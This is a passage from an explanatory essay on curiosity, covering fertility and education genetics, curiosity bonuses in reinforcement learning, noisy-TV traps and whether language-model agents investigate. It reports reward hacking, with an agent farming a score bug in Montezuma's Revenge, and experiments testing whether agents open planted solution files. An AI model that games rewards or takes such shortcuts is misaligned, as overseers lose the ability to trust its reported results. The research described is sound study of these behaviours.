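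Lower pay does not mean lower fitness, however, because people in rich countries do not use most of their income to have more children. Some of the best data come from Iceland, which has almost complete family trees for people born after 1910. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, scored 109,120 Icelanders by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with staying longer in education. The score explains only 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling.

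Women had 0.084 fewer children for each additional standard deviation in their score, and men had 0.054 fewer. These are reductions of about 3 and 2 per cent from averages of 2.84 and 2.73 children. People with high scores mostly had children later. The link with the number of children disappears if one leaves out children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger.

Time in school does not fully explain why people with higher genetic scores had fewer children. Among women with known schooling, each standard deviation of the score went with 0.097 fewer children, and with 0.071 fewer when Kong and colleagues compared women with the same amount of education. Among men with the same score, each extra year of schooling went with slightly more children, although higher scores went with fewer. The average score fell by roughly 0.010 standard deviations per decade among people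 born between 1910 and 1990. Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component, which the score only partly captures, may be falling two or three times as fast.

In other countries, the link between schooling and number of children varies with sex, so there is no general rule that educated people have fewer children. According to *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background*, Estonian women who had only primary schooling bore 0.5 to 0.75 more children on average than women with higher education throughout the twentieth century. Among men in Western populations, more schooling often goes with more children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on schooling ran in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar patterns in the Nordic countries and in some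 American data. It also cites a Wisconsin study in which a genetic tendency towards education reduced the number of children only in men.

The direction of selection may also have changed over time. *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution in educational and cognitive traits* examined regions of the genome that selection seems to have favoured since human ancestors separated from Neanderthals. These regions contain a disproportionate number of variants associated with schooling. This does not show which traits selection favoured, since one variant can affect many, but it suggests that some of the genes that delayed parenthood in twentieth-century Iceland had helped people for a long time before then. Contraception, long training and paid careers for women, which may have contributed to the change, are all recent.

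Schooling is also a poor measure of curiosity. People stay at school because of their parents, their patience or their career plans, and a very curious person may leave early. Openness to experience, a personality trait that covers interest in ideas, art and novelty, is a closer measure. But studies of American adults have found conflicting results on whether open people have more or fewer children, and the answer seems to depend on the generation. The evidence therefore suggests that some people, mainly women, have slightly fewer children because of long education, but we can conclude little from it about curiosity itself.

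Whatever its effect on the fitness of individual scientists, science may be the most successful thing humans have done, measured by surviving descendants. The world had perhaps a few million people before farming and about one billion in 1800, and it has more than eight billion now. Sanitation, vaccines, better crops and synthetic fertiliser account for much of the recent growth. By common estimates, nearly half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which makes nitrogen from the air available to plants.

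Scientific discoveries give scientists no reproductive advantage when everyone shares the benefits, as when a vaccine protects the children of curious and incurious people alike. Isaac Newton had no children, but his physics has helped to feed other people's children. If a taste for research delays parenthood, it could therefore slowly become rarer within a population even while helping that population grow.

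## How is curiosity built into learning machines?

Engineers build something like curiosity into learning programs because the reward that matters often comes too rarely to learn from. Selection seems to have favoured curiosity in animals for much the same reason. A program that starts by acting more or less at random can't improve if none of its actions brings a reward, so the usual remedy is to add a small reward for exploring. This works well in many video games, partly because of how people design them, though other methods now do better on the most famous hard one. Researchers still dispute whether agents that run on language models are curious.

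### Rare rewards

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that became the standard test, an explorer searches a pyramid for treasure while avoiding skulls, laser gates and vanishing bridges. Even a perfect player must take hundreds of steps between some rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

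*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot whose engineer wants it to push a ball that it cannot reach. The robot has to push a joystick that moves a toy crane, which can push the ball. Nearly every movement the robot might try leaves the ball where it is and gets no reward. Rewarding partial success can make things worse. A baby who wants a box of sweets from the top of a cupboard gets closer by crawling to the cupboard and reaching up. A reward for getting closer would teach the baby to reach up, when the solution is to go away and fetch a chair.

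The standard remedy adds a second reward:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. If β is 0.01, 100 units of bonus equal one point of task reward. The agent learns from the sum as it would from any other reward, so engineers can add a bonus without changing the learning method. An engineer usually chooses both the bonus formula and the weight, whereas in the simulations of evolution described earlier, a search selected the reward function.

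### Five bonuses

The simplest bonus rewards novelty, meaning how rarely the agent has met a situation. If n(s) is the number of times it has been in situation s, two common formulas are

bonus = 1/n(s)  or  bonus = 1/√n(s)

With the second formula, the agent earns 1 for its first visit to a room, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting works when there are few situations but fails on a game screen, where a moving skull makes nearly every picture slightly different, so the agent sees most of them only once. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar pictures.

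Surprise is how badly the agent predicted what it then observed. While the agent learns to act, it also trains a model that gives a probability to each possible next observation, x<sub>t+1</sub>, from the current observation, x<sub>t</sub>, and the action, a<sub>t</sub>. The bonus is

bonus = −log p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

If the reward for an event is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, the reward is 1 for a probability of one half and 10 for a probability of one in 1,024. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error.

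Predicting whole pictures works badly, because small irrelevant details can account for most of the error. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues had the model predict a short numerical summary of the next picture instead. They got the summary from a network that learns to work out, from two successive pictures, which action the agent took between them. Such a network tends to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest. If φ(x) is the summary of picture x, and f is the model's prediction, the bonus is the squared distance between the two:

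bonus = ‖f(x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − φ(x<sub>t+1</sub>)‖²

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced, uses prediction error to measure novelty. One neural network, f, starts with random settings and never changes. It turns each picture into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same numbers, and it practises on the pictures the agent has seen. The bonus is its error:

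bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small for familiar kinds of picture and large for new ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers trained the second network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. Because f always gives the same answer to the same picture, randomness in the world does not cause a permanent error. An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a noisy television because it can never learn to predict the noise.

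Information gain is how much an observation changes the learner's model of the world. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis h and revises it after observing x. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

bonus = Σ<sub>h</sub> p(h | x) × log [ p(h | x) / p(h) ]

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it lands tails, the learner knows the coin is fair and gains 1 bit of information. If it lands heads, the learner gains about 0.08 bits. Before the toss, the expected gain is 0.31 bits. Once the learner knows the coin is fair, more tosses give no information, although each one still earns a surprise bonus of 1.

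A learner can gain information in this sense only if it can list the possible hypotheses in advance. Oudeyer objects that a baby can't do this. An infant who sees chairs only as obstacles has no probability to update for the hypothesis that climbing on one would bring sweets within reach. Updating probabilities over many hypotheses also takes a great deal of computing.

Learning progress, the rate at which the learner's predictions are improving, needs only a record of past errors:

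bonus = average squared error over an earlier period − average squared error over the latest period

If a learner's average prediction error on an activity falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the learner gets a reward of 0.3. It gets nothing if the error stays at 0.9 or if it already predicts the activity perfectly. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in 1991 too. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this reward from rewards for the amount of learning, which count any change in the learner's estimates, even for the worse. The paper classes information gain as a measure of the amount of learning.

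Oudeyer's examples show what robots can learn when they are rewarded for learning progress. In the Playground Experiment, a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat had a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. Rewarded for improving its predictions, it first made disorganised movements, then discovered what it could do with the objects, and later found that it could exchange sounds with the other robot. The robot that had to move the ball also succeeded once it could set its own goals and practise those on which it was improving fastest. While practising hand movements, it knocked the joystick by accident and started practising with that. Within a few hours it had learned to move the crane with the joystick and the ball with the crane, although nothing marked the ball as important. Inventing their own goals may help children in a similar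 way.

Other forms of curiosity do not necessarily lead a learner to seek out other agents. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, simulated two agents that moved along a line and received a signal when they crossed each other, each other's shadow or a fixed object. Each agent was rewarded most when a confident prediction turned out wrong. This reward did not make the agents prefer each other to the shadows and objects, but rewards for imitating and influencing each other did.

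All five bonuses are cruder than the curiosity of someone who wants to know how a novel ends, and closer to an animal's taste for new places. Ady and colleagues argue that curious machines should seek a particular missing piece of information and stop when they have it. The bonuses instead reward the agent for whatever situation it happens to reach, and most of them fade as the situation becomes familiar.

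### Playing without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested what curiosity does by itself in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, training agents on surprise alone, with no task reward. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a juggling task, a four-legged simulated robot, two-player *Pong* and two versions of a maze. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against bricks, an agent that earns one point for every moment it stays alive will score well with no other reward.

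Most agents' scores rose anyway. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, curious agents using Pathak's summaries scored more than an agent acting at random, and the figure was 70 per cent with summaries from an untrained random network. A stricter count covering most of the training period gave 71 and 67 per cent. Beating a random player is a low bar, but some curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The four-legged robot developed something like walking. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the game software broke down.

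Agents that ignore points may still collect them because, as Burda and colleagues suggest, game designers lay out their games to keep people interested, so points tend to lie where there is something new to see. *Breakout* fits this explanation, because each brick the ball removes makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. *Montezuma's Revenge* fits too, because an agent has to pick up keys, which earn points, to get into new rooms. When some of the same researchers trained agents on that game with random network distillation alone, the best score in four runs out of five was 6,700. Text adventures provide more direct evidence about designers' intentions. *TextQuests* (2025) notes that classic games from the company Infocom gave points for exploration and cleverness, and that players could often finish a game without getting the maximum score.

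In *Atlantis* and *IceHockey*, though, the curious agents sometimes did worse than random play. In ordinary *Pong*, the agent's rallies kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, so it was trying to keep the ball in play rather than win. The agents also had a reason to stay alive that had little to do with what the designers thought was interesting. Losing sends an agent back to the opening screens, which earn it almost no reward because it has seen them so often. Curiosity will therefore look like skill in any game that sends the player back to the start after a loss.

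The study cannot separate these explanations, because people designed all its games. One could test them by awarding a game's points for arbitrary events and changing nothing else. If the designers' placing of points matters, curious agents should score much lower in the altered version, though surviving longer should still help them wherever points accumulate with time. Until someone runs such a test, the results show that surprise is a good guide in games people enjoy, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would guide an agent in a warehouse or a laboratory.

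Curiosity also helped agents that had a real task. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last, agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with the bonus usually learned to reach it every time. In five Atari games with rare rewards, adding a surprise bonus with a weight of 0.01 raised the average score in four, but the researchers saw no large difference with only three runs of each.

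### What happened to Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018, random network distillation became the first method to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without watching human players or reading the game's internal memory. Burda and colleagues compared it with a surprise bonus and with no bonus on six games with rare rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Surprise bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
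|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The new bonus made a large difference in three of the six games and very little in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, but it seldom completed the level. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that to do so, a player must collect three of the four keys and keep two of them unused until the third-to-last room. Using a key early earns points at once, and the bonus for saving it was too small to outweigh them. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus works well for short-term choices, such as whether to touch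 an object, but not for plans that span a whole level. Once their agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in an agent's experience, which may be why they kept earning a bonus.

A different approach soon overtook the bonuses. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) describes a program that records the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and only then explores. It scored more than 43,000 points without any knowledge of the game and averaged more than 650,000 with some. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a later version that scored well above the human world record of 1.2 million. A likely reason is that a bonus fades with familiarity, so an agent may lose its incentive to return to a corridor before finding out where it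 leads, whereas a program that has recorded the corridor can still go back to it.

Go-Explore is still the leading method. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports a gain over it on this game, which seems to come from cues about keys and doors that the researchers added, though they have not run the comparison that would test this. Bonuses have also become more efficient. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes one that rewards learning progress, with which an agent makes real headway in the game within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

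The game's own score can also mislead an agent. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug that gives an agent points for touching a platform while carrying a key. The key later reappears in the first room, so the agent can fetch it and collect the points again forever, without reaching anywhere new.

### Bonuses for language models

Language models now learn from reward as well. In one common method, the model earns a reward if its final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but it tends to settle early on a narrow range of approaches. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to reward novelty by counting how often similar answers appeared. They turned each worked answer into a numerical summary and sorted the summaries into bins, but most fell into the same few bins, so the counts did not distinguish different lines of reasoning.

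They then rewarded the model for writing what it considered improbable. If q is the problem and the answer consists of T word-pieces, o<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>T</sub>, the bonus is

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ<sub>t</sub> log π(o<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub> … o<sub>t−1</sub>, q)

Here π is the probability that the model itself gave to each piece. With natural logarithms, an answer in which every piece had a probability of one half earns 0.69, and one in which every piece had a probability of 0.9 earns 0.11. A model that learned from this alone could earn as much as it liked by writing nonsense. Dai and colleagues therefore capped it:

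total reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ, α × bonus )

The task reward is r, α scales the bonus, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward so that it cannot turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. The weight ω falls during training. The model gains most from correct answers to which it had assigned a low probability and loses most for wrong answers to which it had assigned a high one.

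On a small model with four billion parameters, the bonus modestly raised the average score on four mathematics tests, from 48.2 to 50.6. It worked best when it was kept strong at first and then removed abruptly. When its weight stayed constant throughout training, the average stayed at 48.2. Another version gave the model several separate estimates of how well an answer was going and rewarded it where they disagreed. Under a different training method, this version with 16 estimates raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6, also a modest gain.

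### Do language-model agents investigate?

Dai and colleagues call their method curiosity-driven, but Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) reject that description in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They object that the bonus measures how unusual the model's writing is by the model's own estimate, which gives the model no information about how the world responds to its actions. Schmidhuber, who proposed two of the original bonuses, co-wrote the paper.

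Amayuelas and colleagues conclude more broadly that current agents explore by chance and should not be called curious. An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The model's internal settings usually stay fixed while the agent works. Raising the randomness of its output, searching through many drafts or looking up documents changes what the model reads or which of its possible outputs it produces, but not the model itself.

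They illustrate the difference with an agent that studies a new material. An agent that only samples generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. From this they derive five requirements and propose a behavioural test for each of the first four.

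| Requirement | What the agent must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | After a set of observations, its error on new cases should fall more than that of an agent that did not get them |
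| Act to learn | Choose actions for what it expects to learn from them | Between actions of similar use for the task, it should prefer the more informative, and the preference should vanish when researchers switch off its intrinsic reward |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the text it learned from has left its working memory | Its accuracy should survive clearing the working memory, but not clearing its long-term store as well |
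| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject that somebody has given it. The fifth matters only for open-ended research. Amayuelas and colleagues count three systems as close:

- WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them as it acts, and chooses actions by how badly the hypotheses predict the results. A version that used learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.
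- SENSEI trains a separate model of the world and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain for lack of experience.
- AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and searches further where the belief moved most. This is a form of information gain.

All three depend on people for the frame of the inquiry. AutoDiscovery comes nearest to choosing its own questions, but people choose its datasets.

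Well-known systems fail the requirements for other reasons. Voyager builds up a library of skills that worked but never scores a prediction. AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist have produced impressive results, but people define the problem or the measure of success. The requirements therefore do not measure how much an agent can discover.

The best counterargument is that a language model does learn while it works, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its working memory. One line of research describes this as an approximate form of updating beliefs. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy their first two requirements, but reply that the task still drives the agent's choices and that the improvement is lost when the text leaves working memory. Reinforcement learning does change a model's settings, but they answer that this happens in training, too early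 to help the agent with what it has just seen.

The reply about choices is weaker than it looks. A programming agent that runs a test to find out which of two causes explains a bug appears to be choosing an action for its information. The third test is meant to measure whether an agent would do so when the information had no use for the task, but Amayuelas and colleagues report no results from it. Half of that test also requires researchers to switch off an intrinsic reward, which they cannot do in a model where nobody has located one. Amayuelas and colleagues claim in general that current agents lack curiosity, but they also say, more cautiously, that when the relevant process may be hidden inside a model, the right verdict is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

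The fourth requirement also goes beyond curiosity, since a person who can no longer form lasting memories can still want to know what is behind a door. The third requirement comes closest to curiosity as a drive, and the first, second and fourth describe what an agent needs to benefit from being curious.

Another counterargument is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues answer it with experiments from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), in which agents were given access to complete solutions to their tasks. The experiments used three sets of tasks: general command-line work, repairs to real software, and everyday chores such as handling email through simulated apps. In the first two, the researchers placed a file called "solution" in the agent's working folder. In the third, they added a command whose description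 said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They measured how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or ran it.

On the command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of attempts but used it in 37 to 50 per cent. On the software repairs, they saw it in 53 to 98 per cent but used it in 6 to 17 per cent. On the chores, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read the description in 97.5 per cent of attempts but tried the command in 0.5 per cent. Naming the file "solution to this specific task, read this first" made no real difference.

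Agents might not have used the solutions because they suspected a trap or thought that using them would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read what agents wrote in the three turns after they saw a solution and did not use it. That model found no cases of suspicion, and in at most 5 per cent of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. On the software repairs, at least 96 per cent never mentioned the solution. The agents therefore most likely overlooked the solutions, but models do not write down everything that affects what they do, and training that discourages shortcuts could influence them without showing in the text.

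The agents could use a solution when something drew their attention to it. Prompting gpt-oss-120b to reflect on what it had just seen raised its use of the solution on the command-line tasks from 37 to 53 per cent, and telling it to find and run the file raised its use to 95 per cent. Allowing the model to reason longer raised the rate from 11 to 37 per cent. Telling it to investigate every file it found raised the rate from 23 to 37 per cent, and also raised its success on the ordinary tasks, without planted solutions, from 40 to 44.5 per cent. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them better at the software repairs but less likely to look at the solution.

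These experiments show less about curiosity than their title suggests. The planted solution was the most useful thing in the environment, so even an agent with no curiosity should have opened it once it understood what it was. The expected value of the information was high, and opening it took only one command. The agents seem to have failed to notice what mattered, which is different from not caring about things that have no use. The models also date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. The rise with longer reasoning suggests that stronger agents would miss less.

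Training may explain part of the failure. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of a model on a broad range of command-line tasks and another only on tasks of the kind they tested. The narrowly trained version did better on a single attempt, succeeding 44 per cent of the time against 35. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version was slightly more likely to succeed at least once, and more likely to try the planted command at least once (42 per cent against 27). The researchers suspect that examples of expert work teach an agent to look for what it already expects, because the results in them almost always fit the plan. They tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to the unexpected, including one in which files vanished and reappeared halfway through a task, but none made agents use the solutions more often.

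## How do curiosity bonuses fail?

Agents with a curiosity bonus can explore too much, unlike the language-model agents that overlook a planted solution. A bonus rewards something that usually accompanies discovery, such as prediction error or rarity, and a learner that maximises the bonus will collect it wherever that is easiest. The best-known trap is randomness, which an agent can watch forever without learning to predict it. A reward for learning progress avoids this trap in principle, but progress is hard to measure. Bonuses can also outweigh the reward for the task, lead an agent away from promising places with nothing to bring it back, or draw it into danger. Animals show something like each of these failures, but usually have protections that the machines lack.

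### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in the games they used to test surprise bonuses, so they built one. They returned to the maze of nine rooms, which agents with a surprise bonus had usually learned to solve, and put a television in it. They also gave the agents an action that changed the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though after long training some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently.

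A better model of the maze would not have helped. Suppose each press of the button switches the television to one of 16 equally likely channels. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/16, so the agent earns 4 bits of surprise from every press and none from a corridor it knows perfectly.

Such traps also occur where nobody has planted them. In Burda and colleagues' study of random network distillation, the agent with a surprise bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous move instead of making the new one, which stops agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. This probably explains much of why the agent with the surprise bonus scored so far below an agent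 with no bonus.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes another trap, in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. The banks move to random places each time the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent trained on surprise alone drove in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. The score alone would have suggested that the bonus was helping it explore, which is another reason to be cautious about the Atari scores of curious agents.

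Pigeons and starlings come closest to this behaviour among animals, because they give up food for early signals of whether food is coming, even though they cannot use them. Each trial creates a new uncertainty that the signal resolves, so the attraction need not wear off. But pigeons appear to like signals that food is coming rather than information as such, so a screen of random dots should not attract them. Some animals may also explore for reasons that have little to do with prediction. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which applies curiosity bonuses to the behaviour of fruit flies, notes that a drive to understand or predict the world does not best explain every kind of exploration. An animal that explores by covering ground has no special reason to stop at a source of noise.

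### The coin and the door

A small example shows why the choice of bonus matters. An agent can toss a coin or push an unfamiliar door, and before each try it predicts the outcome as a number between 0 and 1. Its best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 however the coin lands, so its squared error is always 0.25. Suppose its squared error for the door also starts at 0.25 but halves with every push.

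| Try | Coin: error | Door: error | Coin: progress | Door: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none yet | none yet |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.03125 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error starts with no preference between the door and the coin. After pushing the door once, it prefers the coin and will keep tossing it forever. Two tosses give a total reward of 0.5, as much as pushing the door forever would. An agent rewarded for learning progress has to try each activity twice before it can compare them. It then prefers the door until it has almost mastered it. After that, neither activity gives much reward, so the agent is free to look for something else.

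Visit counts would work for this coin, because after 100 tosses the agent has seen heads and tails about 50 times each and the bonus has fallen to about 0.14. A television is harder to handle because it can show so many pictures. A screen of just 100 black or white dots has more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible patterns, so practically every glance shows the agent a new one and earns the full bonus, which is more than it would get in a familiar room.

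*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses an imaginary machine to prove that a count-based bonus can mislead an agent even when only four observations are possible. The machine's alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play never shows this, and keeps the display flashing random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm itself in both modes.

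Inspection is more informative than play, because an agent that inspected could produce a record just like the player's by generating random digits, whereas the player cannot reconstruct the answer it skipped. Yet over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, the agent that collects the largest count bonus never inspects. An agent that inspects sees almost nothing but zeros afterward, and 100 zeros earn a total bonus of about 18.6, while 50 zeros and 25 each of two other labels earn about 30. A reward for surprise also makes play the better choice, however much the agent values the future.

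### Ignorance and chance

The agent starts with the same error on the coin and the door, but for different reasons. It is uncertain about the door because of its own ignorance, which experience reduces, so this uncertainty is called reducible, or epistemic. Its uncertainty about the coin is irreducible, or aleatoric, because it comes from chance and remains however many tosses the agent sees. An ideal bonus would reward only reducible uncertainty, but the agent observes a single error and cannot tell how much of it comes from each source.

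Whether prediction error is irreducible also depends on the learner. Burda and colleagues point out that error can persist because the model is too simple, because it lacks necessary information, or because training fails to find the best version of it. A lamp on a timer is regular, but it may look random to a curious agent that cannot see or remember the time, and it can trap that agent just as a coin does.

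### Four ways to ignore noise

Pathak's learned summaries tend to drop what the agent cannot affect, so they should leave out a television that changes by itself. They do not help if the agent holds the remote control, because a change of channel is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the summaries keep the noisy picture. In the maze, the television slowed agents that used these summaries as well as agents that used random ones. The summaries can also leave out something important that the agent cannot yet influence.

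Random network distillation avoids permanent error, but it still rewards new pictures. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* an extra action that replaced the next view of the game with random photographs. Agents with random network distillation and agents with Pathak's summaries both got trapped. Random network distillation seems to resist a television only if it shows few enough different pictures.

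Another remedy trains several models and rewards the agent where they disagree. Models that have all seen many coin tosses each predict 0.5, so the bonus is zero. Before an unfamiliar door, three models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the variance of those predictions gives a bonus of about 0.08. But after only a few tosses the models will disagree about the coin too, so the agent wastes time on noise early in training. Training the extra models also takes more computing power.

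Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept a single model and had it predict its own noise. Alongside each prediction, the network estimates a variance, σ², and the agent's bonus is

bonus = squared error − η × σ²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. Training minimises

squared error / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × log σ²

A larger σ² shrinks the first term, which reduces the penalty for errors the network keeps making, but increases the second term, which is weighted by λ. If λ is 1, the best σ² equals the average squared error, which is 0.25 for the coin. If η is also 1, the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

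The calculation also shows the method's weakness. The best σ² equals the average error whatever its cause, so if the network adjusted σ² quickly enough, it would subtract the error due to the agent's ignorance of the door along with the error due to the coin's noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues accept that the method isn't guaranteed to separate the two cleanly, and that noise estimates become less reliable in the unfamiliar territory a curious agent seeks out.

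Subtracting noise still worked in tests. In mazes of four and six rooms, choosing an otherwise useless action filled about half the agent's next view with random values. This greatly reduced exploration by an agent rewarded for prediction error alone, but hardly affected one that subtracted noise. In *Bank Heist*, the agent using this method stayed out of the trap and covered more of the maze, but scored poorly.

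Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose that mammals do something similar, and that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals expected noise. They suggest testing this on mice in a virtual corridor with two zones, one that always sends the animal to the same place and one that sends it to a random place. If acetylcholine signals noise, it should stay high in the random zone after the mice have learned the task, but if it signals ignorance, it should fall in both zones. They simulated the experiment but did not run it on animals.

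*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes a bonus built on learned representations of how situations follow one another in time. An agent with this bonus visited every square of a 256 by 256 grid even though part of the grid showed random colours. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one test with one kind of noise.

### Rewarding progress

Progress is the most natural answer to the coin, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, by Zhibo Hou, Zhiyu An and Wan Du, develops it into a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. Its designers took the idea from evidence that people monitor their own learning progress. The method uses two networks and works as follows:

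1. The main model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The program records the logarithm of its average squared error.
2. The program stores that error, with the observation and action, in a short queue that keeps only recent entries.
3. A second network, the error model, trains on the queue. It learns what error the previous version of the main model would have been expected to make in a given situation.
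4. The bonus is the error model's figure minus the main model's latest error. It stays at zero until the queue is full.
5. After a fixed number of steps, both networks update and the cycle repeats.

Because the method compares logarithms, it rewards proportional improvement. Each time the error on the door halves, the agent earns about 0.69, even when the error is already tiny. Real networks reach an error they cannot reduce, and the bonus then stops. The agent earns about zero on average from the coin throughout.

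A simpler program could keep a copy of the old model and compare it directly with the new one. Hou and colleagues prove that comparing with one particular earlier model can give a negative reward when the agent has gained information, whereas comparing with the average earlier error cannot. In their idealised setting, the reward based on average error is zero when the agent has learned nothing, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. They describe this reward as rising with information gain, but a lower bound does not establish that. The proof also assumes a simple form of noise.

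One test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same picture of a 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The progress reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The reward that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it differed between the two kinds.

They also compared exploration in three versions of a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. One version was quiet, one had a wall of flickering pixels, and in one, standing still produced a random photograph. On average, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,347.6 positions, 95.3 more than agents using the next best method. Another method did slightly better in the quiet maze.

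The clearest comparison used Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control could freeze the car and show the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each method reached.

| Method | Quiet version | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with learned summaries | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
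| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least for Learning Progress Monitoring, but in the quiet version this method explored less than disagreement or surprise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between its five runs. In Atari games with a similar source of noise, its scores fell by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down* and rose by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. It had the best score in four of six comparisons. Its designers ran all these tests, and rival methods might do better with settings chosen by their own designers.

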